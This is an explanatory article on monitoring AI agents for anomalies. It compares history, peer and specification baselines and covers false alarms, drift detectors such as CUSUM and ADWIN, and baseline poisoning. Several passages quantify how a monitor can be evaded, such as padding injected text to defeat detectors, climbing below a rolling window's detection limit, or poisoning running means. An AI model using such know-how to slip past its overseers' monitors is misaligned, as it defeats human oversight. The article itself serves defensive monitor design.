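# Judging AI agent behaviour anomalous: own history, peer agents or a written specification as the reference

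## What a monitor compares an agent with

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client, a payment service or a web browser. The model reads what each tool returns and chooses its next step. An anomaly monitor is a separate program that watches this activity and raises an alarm when it departs from normal. To detect a departure, the monitor needs a reference, which is whatever it compares the agent's behaviour with.

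Monitors commonly use three references. An own-history reference comes from the agent's earlier behaviour. A peer reference comes from the behaviour of other agents with a similar task, role or deployment. A specification is a written statement of what the agent may, must or must not do, in formal rules or ordinary language. Own history and peers both yield a baseline, which is a statistical summary of normal behaviour, such as an average and a measure of the usual variation. A specification needs no observations, because a person can write it before the agent has done anything.

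The idea of judging behaviour against a reference comes from computer security and predates AI agents. In a 1980 technical report, James P. Anderson proposed that an intruder on someone else's account would show up in the audit records through use at odd hours, or through abnormal amounts and patterns of access to data. Axelsson (1999) pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that "abnormal" implies some notion of what is normal for a given user. Axelsson separated anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for the user or computer as suspect, from policy detection, which relies on deciding in advance which behaviour is undesirable. NIDES, an intrusion-detection system from the research institute SRI, learned separate profiles of normal behaviour for individual users, for groups and for the whole system. The survey *Log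 Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) includes both approaches when it defines anomaly detection for agents as finding departures from "normal or expected" behaviour. A monitor can use an agent's history and its peers to judge what is normal, and a specification to judge what its operator expects.

### From a trace to an alarm

A monitor usually works from a trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's actions with their inputs and results. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write a trace as

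τ = (s₁, …, sₘ), with each step s = (a, u, o),

where a is the name of the tool, u the arguments that the agent passed to it and o the observation that came back. For an agent that handles refunds, one step might hold the tool "issue refund", an order number and an amount as its arguments, and a payment confirmation as the observation. The detector turns the whole trace into a number, the score f(τ), and flags the trace if f(τ) reaches a threshold θ.

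Before it can compute a score, the monitor must reduce the trace to measured features. Abbasi and colleagues gave their simplest detector ten features, including the length of the trace, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write or change something. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an individual proposal that no standards body has adopted, lists events per minute, the mix of event types, the number of distinct tools, the cost of each task and the hours at which the agent works. The choice of features matters because a monitor that counts refunds but ignores their amounts will not flag an agent that issues the usual number of refunds at ten times the usual value.

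Attackers can also manipulate some features. Abbasi and colleagues studied agents that attackers hijack by planting instructions in the text that a tool returns. Their detectors relied heavily on the length of the planted text, which the attacker writes. Adding 1,200 characters to it cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77.1% to 3.3%. The researchers measured only the effect on the detectors' scores, not whether the longer injections would still have fooled the agent.

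A trace of tool calls shows that an agent ran a command, but it may not show what the command did on the machine. The tool in *AgentSpy* (2026) works at a lower level. It runs the agent inside a small virtual machine and applies rules to the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system.

The threshold determines how easily the monitor raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more bad behaviour but also flags more normal behaviour. The detection rate is the share of bad behaviour that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal behaviour that it flags. A monitor that flags everything scores 100% on both, so neither rate means much alone.

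### One refund agent, three scores

The rest of this section uses an invented example. A shop runs 21 agents that issue refunds. One of them averages 40 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 5 (roughly, the typical distance of a day's count from the average). Its 20 peers have a median of 42 refunds a day and a spread of 6. The specification allows each agent up to 100 refunds a day and requires a person's approval for any refund above $200.

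For own history, the score is the distance of today's count from the agent's own mean, in standard deviations:

own-history score = (today's count − own mean) / own standard deviation

For peers, it is the distance from the median of the other agents on the same day, in units of their spread:

peer score = (today's count − peer median) / peer spread

Cloudera's *Statistical Outlier Detection*, part of the manual for a data-processing product, gives a standard version of this formula. The spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their own median, and a constant rescales the result. A few extreme values have little influence on the median or the median absolute deviation.

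The specification check has only two outcomes:

specification check = 1 if the trace breaks any rule, otherwise 0

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when either statistical score reaches 3 or −3, or when the specification check returns 1. On an ordinary day with 46 refunds, the own-history score is 1.2, the peer score is about 0.7, and the monitor raises no alarm. The own-history score would trigger an alarm at 55 refunds or more, or at 25 or fewer. If daily counts followed the bell curve exactly, about 0.27% of ordinary days would still trigger this alarm, or roughly one day a year for each agent.

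Specification checks look much the same in published work. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec, a tool that enforces rules on agents, by replaying recorded traces through it step by step. The rules covered destructive file deletion, sending data out by web request and access to system files. A trace counted as unsafe if any rule fired, with no numerical threshold. Someone has to supply the rules, but they can come from existing text. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts them from the agent's own prompt and checks its traces against them. A specification can also include a numerical limit. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a trading agent whose documentation specifies responses in under 200 milliseconds, but whose measured response time over 30 days is 220 milliseconds. The monitor flags the mismatch even if 220 milliseconds has been normal for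 that agent from the start.

Now take three days on which the references disagree.

| Day | Refunds issued | Own-history score | Peer score | Specification check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a slow climb | 90 | 1.2 | **8.0** | 0 |
| Holiday | 90 | **10.0** | 0.0 | 0 |
| One unapproved $250 refund | 40 | 0.0 | −0.3 | **1** |

Suppose an agent's refunds rise by half a refund a day, from 40 a day to 90 over 100 days. A monitor that compares the agent with its own history raises no alarm, because it uses a rolling baseline of the last 30 days, and the mean for that period has risen to about 82. Checking against the specification raises no alarm either, because the specification allows 100 refunds a day. Only a comparison with peer agents, which still issue 42 a day, makes 90 look anomalous.

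On the holiday, every agent in the shop jumps to 90. The peer median is therefore also 90, so the agent's peer score is zero. But the agent's own historical mean is 40, and 90 is ten standard deviations above that mean.

The $250 refund falls on a day when the agent issues exactly 40 refunds. Adding refund size as a feature might not help. If the agent pays out $250 every week with approval, the amount is ordinary, and the problem is the missing approval. A rule that requires approval based on the refund amount detects this immediately.

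These results depend on the settings as much as on the references. The slow climb would also have scored 10 against the agent's own history if the shop had computed the baseline once, from a period it had approved, and kept it as a fixed reference. A daily limit of 80 refunds would have flagged both the climb and the holiday. If all 21 agents had climbed slowly together, perhaps because they run on the same model, the peer score would have stayed near zero. The holiday alarm would go away if the monitor compared holidays with earlier holidays. *Descriptive Statistics-Based Methods for Outlier Detection in Time Series* recommends the same approach for seasonal data, with the example of a temperature of 75°F, which is unremarkable over a whole year but odd in January. A new agent, however, has no record of earlier holidays to compare with.

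### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A statistical score measures how unusual a day was, and a specification check establishes whether the agent broke a rule, but neither can show whether the agent did any harm. In the example, the holiday rush set off an alarm but was harmless. The slow climb may mean that customers have discovered a phrase that always gets them a refund, or only that a manager has been sending this agent more of the work. The customer who received $250 may have been owed it.

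People also often behave in unusual but harmless ways. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an example from a security leader in healthcare, in which an authorised user may access the organisation's systems several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag someone who is doing their job.

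Written rules produce the same kind of error when they were designed for a different kind of actor. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports that AI coding assistants set off rules in the company's security software that target human intruders. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (2026) reports that the triggers in a week of data included decrypting browser credentials, listing the contents of Windows' credential store, downloading files with built-in system tools and writing to the startup folder. The agents were not malicious. Such actions were a good sign of an intruder until developers' assistants began to perform them too, and the rules had not changed to account for this.

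Harmful behaviour can also look entirely normal. Suppose the refund agent has always paid a third of its refunds to fraudsters, in small amounts, and its peers do the same. Its own-history score is zero, its peer score is close to zero, and it has broken no rule. Sharif concedes that the proposed framework cannot detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the statistical baseline, and therefore wants an agent's components checked before deployment.

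Failures to act are hard to detect for a related reason. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), many detectors look for failures that change the structure of a run, for instance by making the agent repeat steps. An agent that skips a necessary step leaves a trace of ordinary text and tool use. A specification can catch the omission only if it requires the step. The AgentSpec test in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* ran into this limit because the default rules covered low-level operations such as deleting files, while the test set contained failures such as an agent drifting out of its role or rewriting its goal.

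### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a monitor with good error rates can produce alarms that are nearly all false, because bad behaviour is rare. Suppose the shop's agents handle 10,000 sessions a day, of which one is bad. The monitor detects 90% of bad sessions and has a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day it raises 0.9 true alarms, and 1% of the 9,999 good sessions gives 99.99 false ones. That is 111 false alarms for every true one. The general formula for the share of alarms that are true, which statisticians call precision, is

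precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of sessions that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. With the shop's numbers it comes to 0.9%.

Lowering the false positive rate, f, improves precision far more than raising the detection rate does. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% lifts precision only to 1.0%, while cutting f from 1% to 0.01% lifts it to 47%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a small computer installation with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of the alarms would be true. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, and Axelsson expected people to stop responding to alarms. Axelsson also doubted that even policy detection could reach one in 100,000 while catching at least half of the intrusions, so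 using a specification as the reference does not guarantee a low enough false positive rate.

Agents probably make the base-rate problem worse. Axelsson expected faster computers to generate more ordinary records without a matching rise in attacks, and Sharif estimates that agents generate events at ten to a thousand times the rate of human users. *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026), a review of about 16.9 million alerts by the security vendor Intezer, found that only 0.43% were related to AI, but the monthly number of those alerts rose by 685% between February and June.

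Published test results can hide how often a detector's alarms will be false, because test sets contain far more bad behaviour than a working system is likely to meet. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then calculated how their own detectors would perform if attacks were 2% of sessions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means it would rank a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen normal session 87.9% of the time, yet it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Its alarms would be true 11.7% of the time if the normal sessions were all plainly harmless, but only 3.9% of the time if they were chosen to be difficult.

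*StepShield* (2026) gives a more encouraging figure. Its best detector, a language model that judges the agent's behaviour, caught 95.4% of rogue runs with a false positive rate of 5.6%. In the test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, which the paper calls a realistic base rate. At that rate, about 60% of the detector's alarms were true, compared with 9% for a detector based on fixed patterns, which had a false positive rate of 78%. Whether 8.1% is realistic depends on the deployment. At the refund shop's rate of one bad session in 10,000, the better detector would raise almost 590 false alarms for each true one.

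Suppose a monitor combines own history, peers and the specification, each with a false positive rate of 1% and independent errors. If any one of them can raise an alarm, the shop gets about 297 false alarms a day, compared with 100 from a single reference. If two must agree, it gets about three, but the monitor misses the slow climb, the holiday and the $250 refund, because each of those days looked anomalous against only one reference.

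A third option is to flag any session that departs from any of the references, then examine the flagged sessions more closely. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that uses lightweight statistical detectors to pick out unusual sessions and a slower analysis to assess whether the flagged activity was unauthorised or merely complicated. In the shop's case, with the original 100 false alarms a day, a second stage that dismissed 99% of them and kept 90% of the true alarms would leave about one false alarm a day against 0.8 true ones. To do that well, the second stage would have to judge whether the behaviour was harmful, which it could not do by measuring again how unusual the behaviour was.

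## Mathematical results on slow change

The refund agent whose daily count climbed from 40 to 90 is an example of concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates data. Machine-learning researchers have studied such change since the 1980s, mainly because it makes predictive models wrong. A spam filter trained on last year's mail gets worse as spammers change their wording. The usual definition treats each observation as a pair, the input X and the correct response y. Drift has occurred between times t₀ and t₁ if the joint distribution of the two has changed:

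P at t₀ of (X, y) ≠ P at t₁ of (X, y).

### Kinds of drift

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) sorts drift by how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift is a switch from one state to another, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. Incremental drift passes through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new states alternate while the new one becomes more common, as when a reader moves from news about houses to news about holiday homes but keeps going back to the old topic for a while. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns, as happens in fashion. A single odd value is an outlier and does not count as drift.

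The refund agent's climb of half a refund a day is incremental drift. The drift would be gradual if the agent handled a few sessions a day in some new way, then more, until it handled all of them that way. The daily count might rise identically in both cases, but in the gradual case a monitor that examined single sessions could find the new behaviour on the first day. The holiday rush is recurring drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that research on this type concentrates on quickly finding the earlier state that matches best. The shop's monitor could similarly compare this holiday with the last one.

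A second classification concerns what has changed. The joint distribution splits into two factors,

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X),

where P(X) describes the inputs and P(y | X) the correct response to a given input. A change in P(X) alone is virtual drift, and a change in P(y | X) is real drift. If the shop sells a batch of faulty kettles, more customers ask for refunds, but the right answer to each request stays the same. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, the requests may look the same as before while the right answer to many of them changes. Gama and colleagues point out that real drift of this kind is invisible in the inputs, so methods for detecting it typically need feedback on whether the model's predictions were correct.

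Neither P(X) nor P(y | X) describes what the agent does. If an agent begins to approve requests it used to refuse, under the same policy and with the same customers, P(action | X) has changed while the other two have not. Agent monitoring is usually meant to detect this third kind of change. It can use methods from the drift literature by treating the agent's own actions as the data, but a rise in refunds could then come from faulty kettles, a new policy or a changed agent, and the refund count alone is not enough to tell which.

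### Adapting to a change and judging it

Most drift methods exist to keep a model accurate. Gama and colleagues describe a basic loop in which the model makes a prediction, the true answer arrives later, and the system uses that answer to measure the error and update the model. For every type of drift except recurring drift, Lu and colleagues describe the aim as minimising the drop in accuracy and recovering as fast as possible. Some methods skip detection and retrain on new data as it arrives.

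*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives a general algorithm that keeps a buffer of recent examples and tests each new prediction. When the error measure crosses a threshold, the algorithm reports drift, retrains the model on the buffer and empties the buffer. This is sensible for a spam filter, which should adapt when the world changes. In a monitor, the same retraining would make the agent's new behaviour the definition of normal before anyone had decided whether it was acceptable.

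Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, treat monitoring as a separate goal, which is to detect and describe a change so that an operator can respond. They argue that detectors based on a model's error are generally unsuitable for monitoring, because the data can change without affecting the error. For example, a refund agent might keep making correct decisions while starting to read far more customer records than it needs.

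The difference in goals also limits how useful the field's experiments are to a designer of monitors. Khan and Sadaoui tested 15 methods on eight datasets and scored them by the AUROC of the classifier that was retrained after each detected drift. A method can score well despite a few unnecessary retrainings, which do a classifier little harm but would each be a false alarm in a monitor. The gradual drifts in their tests also took only 1,000 of 40,000 examples to complete, after which the data were stable again, whereas the refund agent's climb does not level off.

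### Why a rolling window absorbs a steady climb

Gama and colleagues warn that windowing may fail "if slow change lasts longer than the window size". A short calculation shows why. Suppose a quantity rises by d at every step, and the monitor compares today's value with the mean of the previous n values. Yesterday's value is d below today's, the one before is 2d below, and the oldest in the window is nd below. The gap between today's value and the window mean is the average of these differences:

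gap = d(1 + 2 + … + n) / n = d(n + 1) / 2.

The gap between the value and the window mean grows during the first n steps, because the window still contains values from before the climb. After that, the window mean rises by d per step, as fast as the value itself, so the gap stays constant while the total change grows without limit.

Exponential smoothing gives the same result without a window. Here the monitor updates its baseline b by moving it a fraction w of the way towards each new value x:

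new b = (1 − w) × old b + w × x.

Each update closes a share w of the existing gap e, and the next step of the climb adds d, so the next gap is (1 − w)e + d. The gap stops changing when e = (1 − w)e + d, which gives e = d/w. With a smoothing weight of w = 2/(n + 1), the gap settles at d(n + 1)/2, the same lag as a window of n values.

For the refund agent, d is 0.5 and n is 30, so the gap settles at 0.5 × 31/2 = 7.75 refunds. With a standard deviation of 5, the score is 1.55, so an alarm set at three standard deviations does not go off, whether the agent has reached 90 refunds a day or 900. The slow climb in the earlier table scored lower, at 1.2, because that monitor recomputed the standard deviation from the same 30 days, and the climb raised it from 5 to about 6.6. When the standard deviation is recomputed this way, the score cannot exceed about 1.8 once a steady climb fills the window,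 however steep the climb. After its first days, a steep climb can therefore trigger the alarm only by chance.

Real counts vary from day to day, so an unusually busy day can make the climbing agent set off the alarm. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, and the monitor keeps the standard deviation at 5, this would happen about once every 13 days. If the monitor recomputes the standard deviation, it would happen roughly once every 115 days. An agent that is not climbing at all sets off the alarm about once a year, so an operator could easily dismiss the occasional extra alarm as noise.

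A longer window helps, since the gap grows with n. A window of 59 days would bring the refund agent's score to exactly three. But for any window, an alarm set at k standard deviations of size σ does not go off if the daily climb is below 2kσ/(n + 1). For the 30-day window this limit is 0.97 refunds a day, or about 350 extra refunds a day after a year. An attacker who knew the window could choose a rate just below the limit.

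A score for a single day uses little of the evidence of the climb that remains in the window. Hinder and colleagues prove that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and time. Without drift, the date gives no information about the values. This suggests testing for a trend inside the window. A straight line fitted to the refund agent's last 30 days would have a slope of 0.5 a day with a standard error of about 0.11, which puts the trend 4.7 standard errors from zero. With an alarm set at three standard errors, this test would miss slopes below about 0.32 a day. It also shows only that the agent is changing, so if the climb stops at 90 and the agent stays there, the trend and the alarm both disappear within a month.

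### Fixed and growing references

The refund agent's score against a fixed reference, with the approved mean of 40 and standard deviation of 5, rises by 0.1 a day and reaches three on day 30, at 55 refunds. Random variation would probably trigger the alarm sooner, with about a 54% chance that at least one day crosses the upper line by day 19.

Hinder and colleagues also describe growing windows, which keep their starting point and add each new observation. Suppose the shop begins with 30 approved days and keeps adding to them. The climb raises the baseline, but each new day has less weight as the window grows, and the gap keeps widening. With the standard deviation held at 5, the score reaches three on day 43. A growing reference therefore detects the climb, but later than a fixed one does. After a very long climb, its mean would not describe any period of the agent's work.

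A fixed reference keeps flagging legitimate change. If a manager permanently moves more work to the agent and its count rises to 60 a day, the score is four on an average day until someone approves a new baseline. A fixed reference therefore takes a lot of work to maintain for an agent whose model, tools and workload often change. If staff approve new baselines automatically whenever the alarms become annoying, the reference is no longer really fixed. It follows the agent's behaviour in steps rather than continuously.

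For some features, a compromise is to use a reference that moves only when performance improves, so that a slow decline cannot shift it. The Drift Detection Method, which Gama and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both describe, works this way. It tracks a model's error rate p and its standard deviation s, and stores the values from the moment when their sum was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches the stored p plus twice the stored s, and signals drift when it reaches the stored p plus three times the stored s. A monitor could treat an agent's rate of rejected tool calls in the same way, but not its number of refunds, because neither a rise nor a fall in that number is good in itself.

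### CUSUM

A threshold on single days wastes information, because ten days in a row at one standard deviation above normal are much stronger evidence of change than one such day. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method published by E. S. Page in 1954 that adds up the deviations. In its simplest form, for detecting a rise, it works as follows:

1. Take today's own-history score, z.
2. Subtract an allowance k, which is the amount of deviation that the operator will tolerate.
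3. Add the result to yesterday's sum S, and replace the sum with zero if it has become negative:

   new S = max(0, old S + z − k).

4. Raise an alarm when S exceeds the alarm level h, then reset S to zero.

On ordinary days z averages zero, so subtracting the allowance k keeps the sum S close to zero. When the average of z exceeds k, S starts to climb. To detect a fall in z, the monitor runs a second sum with the signs reversed.

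This example uses a fixed reference, an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5. The allowance and alarm level are conventional settings, not values measured on AI agents. The refund agent's sum stays at zero through day 5. On day 6 its score is 0.6 and the sum rises to 0.1. The following days add 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on, until the sum reaches 5.5 on day 15 and triggers the alarm. The table omits random variation, keeps the standard deviation at 5 and continues the sum after the alarm.

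| Day of the climb | Refunds | Score against last 30 days | Score against fixed reference | CUSUM on fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.5 | 0.47 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 47.5 | 1.15 | 1.5 | **5.5** |
| 30 | 55 | 1.55 | **3.0** | **32.5** |
| 60 | 70 | 1.55 | **6.0** | **154** |
| 100 | 90 | 1.55 | **10.0** | **456** |

CUSUM can partly correct the weakness of a rolling reference. The score against the last 30 days stops rising at 1.55, but that is 1.05 above the allowance, so the running sum keeps growing and passes 5 on day 17. This fails when the climb is so slow that the constant gap is smaller than the allowance. With a 30-day window, that happens when the daily count rises by less than 0.16 refunds each day, a rate that would add about 59 refunds a day after a year. With a fixed reference, the score eventually passes any allowance.

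The allowance comes from a more general version of CUSUM. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, define CUSUM using the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable an observation is after the change than before it. If the values follow a bell curve whose mean jumps by s standard deviations, this ratio is s(z − s/2). Dividing by s leaves z − s/2, so the best allowance is half the jump that the operator wants to detect. An allowance of 0.5 is therefore best for detecting a jump of one standard deviation, or five refunds a day.

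Lorden showed that, as the permitted rate of false alarms approaches zero, no method has a shorter worst-case expected delay than CUSUM. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure at any permitted rate. The proofs assume that observations are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known. Refund counts are not independent if Mondays are always busy or one bad shipment affects a whole week. The distributions are not known either, because nobody knows in advance how an agent will change and the normal mean is only an estimate.

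An error in that estimate can make false alarms much more frequent because CUSUM accumulates it every day. A mean computed from 30 days has a standard error of about 0.9 refunds. With a correct mean, the refund agent's upward CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every 940 days, according to a standard approximation for independent bell-curve data. If the estimated mean is one standard error too low, the interval shrinks to about 220 days.

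A related method applies exponential smoothing to the agent's recent values instead of the baseline, then compares the smoothed value with a fixed mean. The surveys call this an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) and suggest a weight of 0.2. With an alarm at three standard deviations of the smoothed value, it would flag the refund agent on day 14. Lu and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the fixed mean with a growing reference, the average of all data so far. Two monitors that use exponential smoothing can therefore respond to slow change in opposite ways, depending on whether they smooth the behaviour or the baseline.

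### ADWIN

The window length n is hard to choose in advance. Gama and colleagues note that a short window adapts quickly but is less accurate in stable periods, while a long one has the opposite strengths. ADWIN, or adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, removes the choice by letting the data set the length. It proceeds in four steps:

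1. Add each new value to a window W.
2. Consider every way of cutting W into an older part W₀ and a newer part W₁.
3. For each cut, compare the difference between the means of the two parts with a threshold ε.
4. If some difference exceeds ε, report a change and drop the older part. Otherwise let the window grow.

Gama and colleagues give the threshold as

ε = √( (1 / 2m) × ln(4|W| / δ) ),

where |W| is the number of values in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, and δ is a confidence parameter that the operator sets. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer. The method assumes that the values are independent and lie between 0 and 1, or within some known range that can be rescaled to it. It makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so it does not need a bell curve, and Bifet and Gavaldà prove bounds on its rates of both false positives and false negatives.

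This generality makes ADWIN slow when data are scarce. Suppose the monitor divides the daily refund counts by 100, the limit in the specification, and sets δ to 0.2, the default that Gama and colleagues mention. With 30 days in each part, ε is 0.34, so the two means must differ by 34 refunds a day. If the window starts with 30 approved days and then the climb begins, ADWIN reports a change on about day 88, when the agent is issuing 84 refunds a day. With 1,000 observations in each part, a difference of 0.073 would be enough, so ADWIN suits a stream of individual tool calls better than a series of daily totals.

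After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part of its window, which here includes the whole approved period, and keeps only the climb. This is the right response for a model that must adapt to changing data. But a monitor that uses ADWIN should store the approved period separately, because the first alarm will otherwise erase the standard for judging the change.

*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) analyses ADWIN under gradual change. If the mean moves by at most b per step, the window is likely to grow to a length of order b^(−2/3). Over a window of length L, the mean can move by about bL, while random error hides differences smaller than about 1/√L, and the two are equal when L = b^(−2/3). A climb that is eight times slower thus gives a window about four times as long. The paper also proves that ADWIN's error per step approaches zero when the change is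 slow enough relative to the length of the stream. This is useful for estimating the current mean accurately, but it also means that the estimate follows a drifting agent closely.

### Detection delay and false alarms

Every method above can react faster if the operator accepts more false alarms. For CUSUM on the fixed reference, the alarm level h sets this trade-off. The dates below ignore random variation. The false-alarm intervals come from the same approximation as before and apply to a single agent with a correct baseline.

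| Alarm level h | Alarm on the slow climb | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | day 13 | about 120 days |
| 4 | day 14 | about 340 days |
| 5 | day 15 | about 940 days |
| 8 | day 18 | about 19,000 days |

In a shop with 21 such agents, a level of 5 would produce a false alarm about every 45 days, and a level of 8 about every two and a half years. Three more days of delay seem a small price. The exchange is this favourable because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. For a sudden change, Liang and colleagues give the approximation

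delay ≈ |ln α| / D,

where α is the false alarm rate, one divided by the average time to a false alarm, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change each observation provides on average. For a jump of s standard deviations in a bell curve, D is s²/2. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, a jump of five refunds a day takes about 14 days to detect, while a jump of half that size takes about 55. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds less than five days to the first figure.

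Liang and colleagues extend the theory to behaviour that keeps changing after the change begins. They add up the expected evidence from each step, and the delay is roughly the time that this total takes to reach |ln α|. Their own application is a new wave of a pandemic, in which case numbers grow exponentially. For a linear climb of c standard deviations a day, the evidence on the i-th day is (ci)²/2. The total after n days is about c²n³/6, which gives

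delay ≈ (6|ln α| / c²)^(1/3).

The refund agent's count rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day, so with one false alarm per 1,000 days the formula gives a delay of 16 days. The formula is most accurate when false alarms are very rare, and it assumes that the monitor knows the normal distribution and the form of the rise. If the count rose ten times more slowly, by one refund every 20 days, the delay would be about 75 days, but the count would rise by fewer than four refunds in that time.

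No method catches every drift. Hinder and colleagues observe that for any amount of data, some change is too small to detect. They therefore prioritise controlling false alarms, because very mild drifts usually do less harm. This is reasonable with a fixed reference, even if the change never stops, because a mild drift eventually becomes a large deviation. A rolling reference undermines the argument, since a drift too slow to notice this month will be just as hard to notice next year, when the agent's behaviour may have changed greatly.

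## Mathematical results on poisoned baselines

Poisoning means deliberately feeding data to a monitor to shift its baseline. An agent that drifts innocently may stop changing or set off an alarm by chance, but an attacker who understands the monitor can keep each change small enough to pass until the baseline has moved as far as the attack requires. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how far and how fast an attacker can shift a baseline that is a running mean. They studied network traffic, but the mathematics applies to any monitor that learns normal behaviour by averaging.

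### The detector and the attacker

The detector treats each observation as a point x, whose coordinates are the measured features. It computes the mean c of n training points and flags a new observation if it lies further from the mean than a fixed radius r:

flag x if ‖x − c‖ > r.

The detector updates the mean with every observation it accepts and discards every one it flags. For the refund agent, with the daily count as the only feature, c is 40 refunds. With an alarm at three standard deviations, r is 15.

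The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular observation that now lies outside the radius. The attacker can add observations but cannot alter old ones or change the mean directly. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and its training data, on the principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

They measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, which is the distance that the mean has moved towards the attack, in units of the radius:

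D = (current mean − original mean) · a / r,

where a is a vector of length one that points from the original mean to the attack. For the refund agent, a displacement of 1 means that the mean has moved from 40 to 55 refunds a day. Before the monitor will accept 90 refunds a day, the mean must reach 75, which is a displacement of 35/15, or about 2.33.

### Full memory and finite windows

Suppose the detector keeps all its data. An accepted observation lies at most one radius from the current mean. The first one added to n training points has a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the new mean, the next has a weight of 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i observations from the attacker, the displacement is therefore at most

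1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The formula implies that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) observations to achieve a displacement of D. This number grows exponentially with the displacement, as Nelson and Joseph had already found in 2006. The detector's growing memory protects it from the attacker but also makes it slow to follow legitimate changes.

A detector with a finite memory forgets old data, so each new observation keeps the same weight of 1/n, however many came before. The largest possible displacement is then

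D = i/n.

This result is exact for exponential smoothing with a weight of 1/n. It also holds on average for a detector that replaces a randomly chosen point in its memory. The table gives the number of observations an attacker needs when n is 1,000 and the attacker supplies all new data.

| Displacement | Full memory | Finite memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 650 | 500 |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
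| 2 | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

The refund agent has one observation a day and a 30-day baseline. If random variation is ignored, it would need at least 280 days to reach a displacement of 2.33 against a detector with full memory, but only 70 against exponential smoothing with a weight of 1/30. The steady climb of half a refund a day triggered the growing reference's alarm on day 43, so an attacker would have to climb ever more slowly to avoid it.

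An ordinary rolling window, which drops its oldest point, is easier to poison than the formula i/n implies, because the points that leave the window at first are all normal ones that had been holding the mean back. Applying the same reasoning step by step gives a displacement of 2 after about 1,160 observations instead of 2,000. Kloft and Laskov treat the rolling window as essentially equivalent to exponential smoothing, and its displacement does also grow linearly in the long run. The mean can then move by almost 2r/n per observation, which matches the earlier limit on a climb that a rolling window will not detect.

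A detector could instead drop the stored point most similar to the new one, which keeps the memory varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 features. The displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster with more features. With many features, the rule was even less secure than exponential smoothing.

### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

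The results so far assume that every new observation comes from the attacker. Now suppose that only a share v does, while the rest are normal observations centred on the original mean. An observation from the attacker can raise the displacement by at most 1/n. A normal observation pulls the mean back by 1/n of the distance it has moved, which lowers the displacement by D/n on average. The expected change at each step is therefore at most

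v/n − (1 − v)D/n.

The further the mean moves, the harder the normal data pull it back. The two effects balance when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

v / (1 − v).

If an attacker supplies 5% of the data, the displacement is capped at about 0.053, no matter how long the attack lasts. The cap rises to 0.25 at a share of 20%, 1 at 50% and 9 at 90%. The size of the memory affects how quickly the displacement approaches the cap, but not the cap itself. To reach a displacement of 2, an attacker must supply at least two thirds of the data.

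The cap applies to the average result over many attacks, so in a single attack the mean can move further by chance. For a 5% share and n = 1,000, the paper's variance bound limits the long-run standard deviation to about 0.024, and this limit shrinks as the memory grows. The proof also requires normal observations to be independent and have a constant average. If normal behaviour drifts, normal observations no longer pull the mean back to its starting point.

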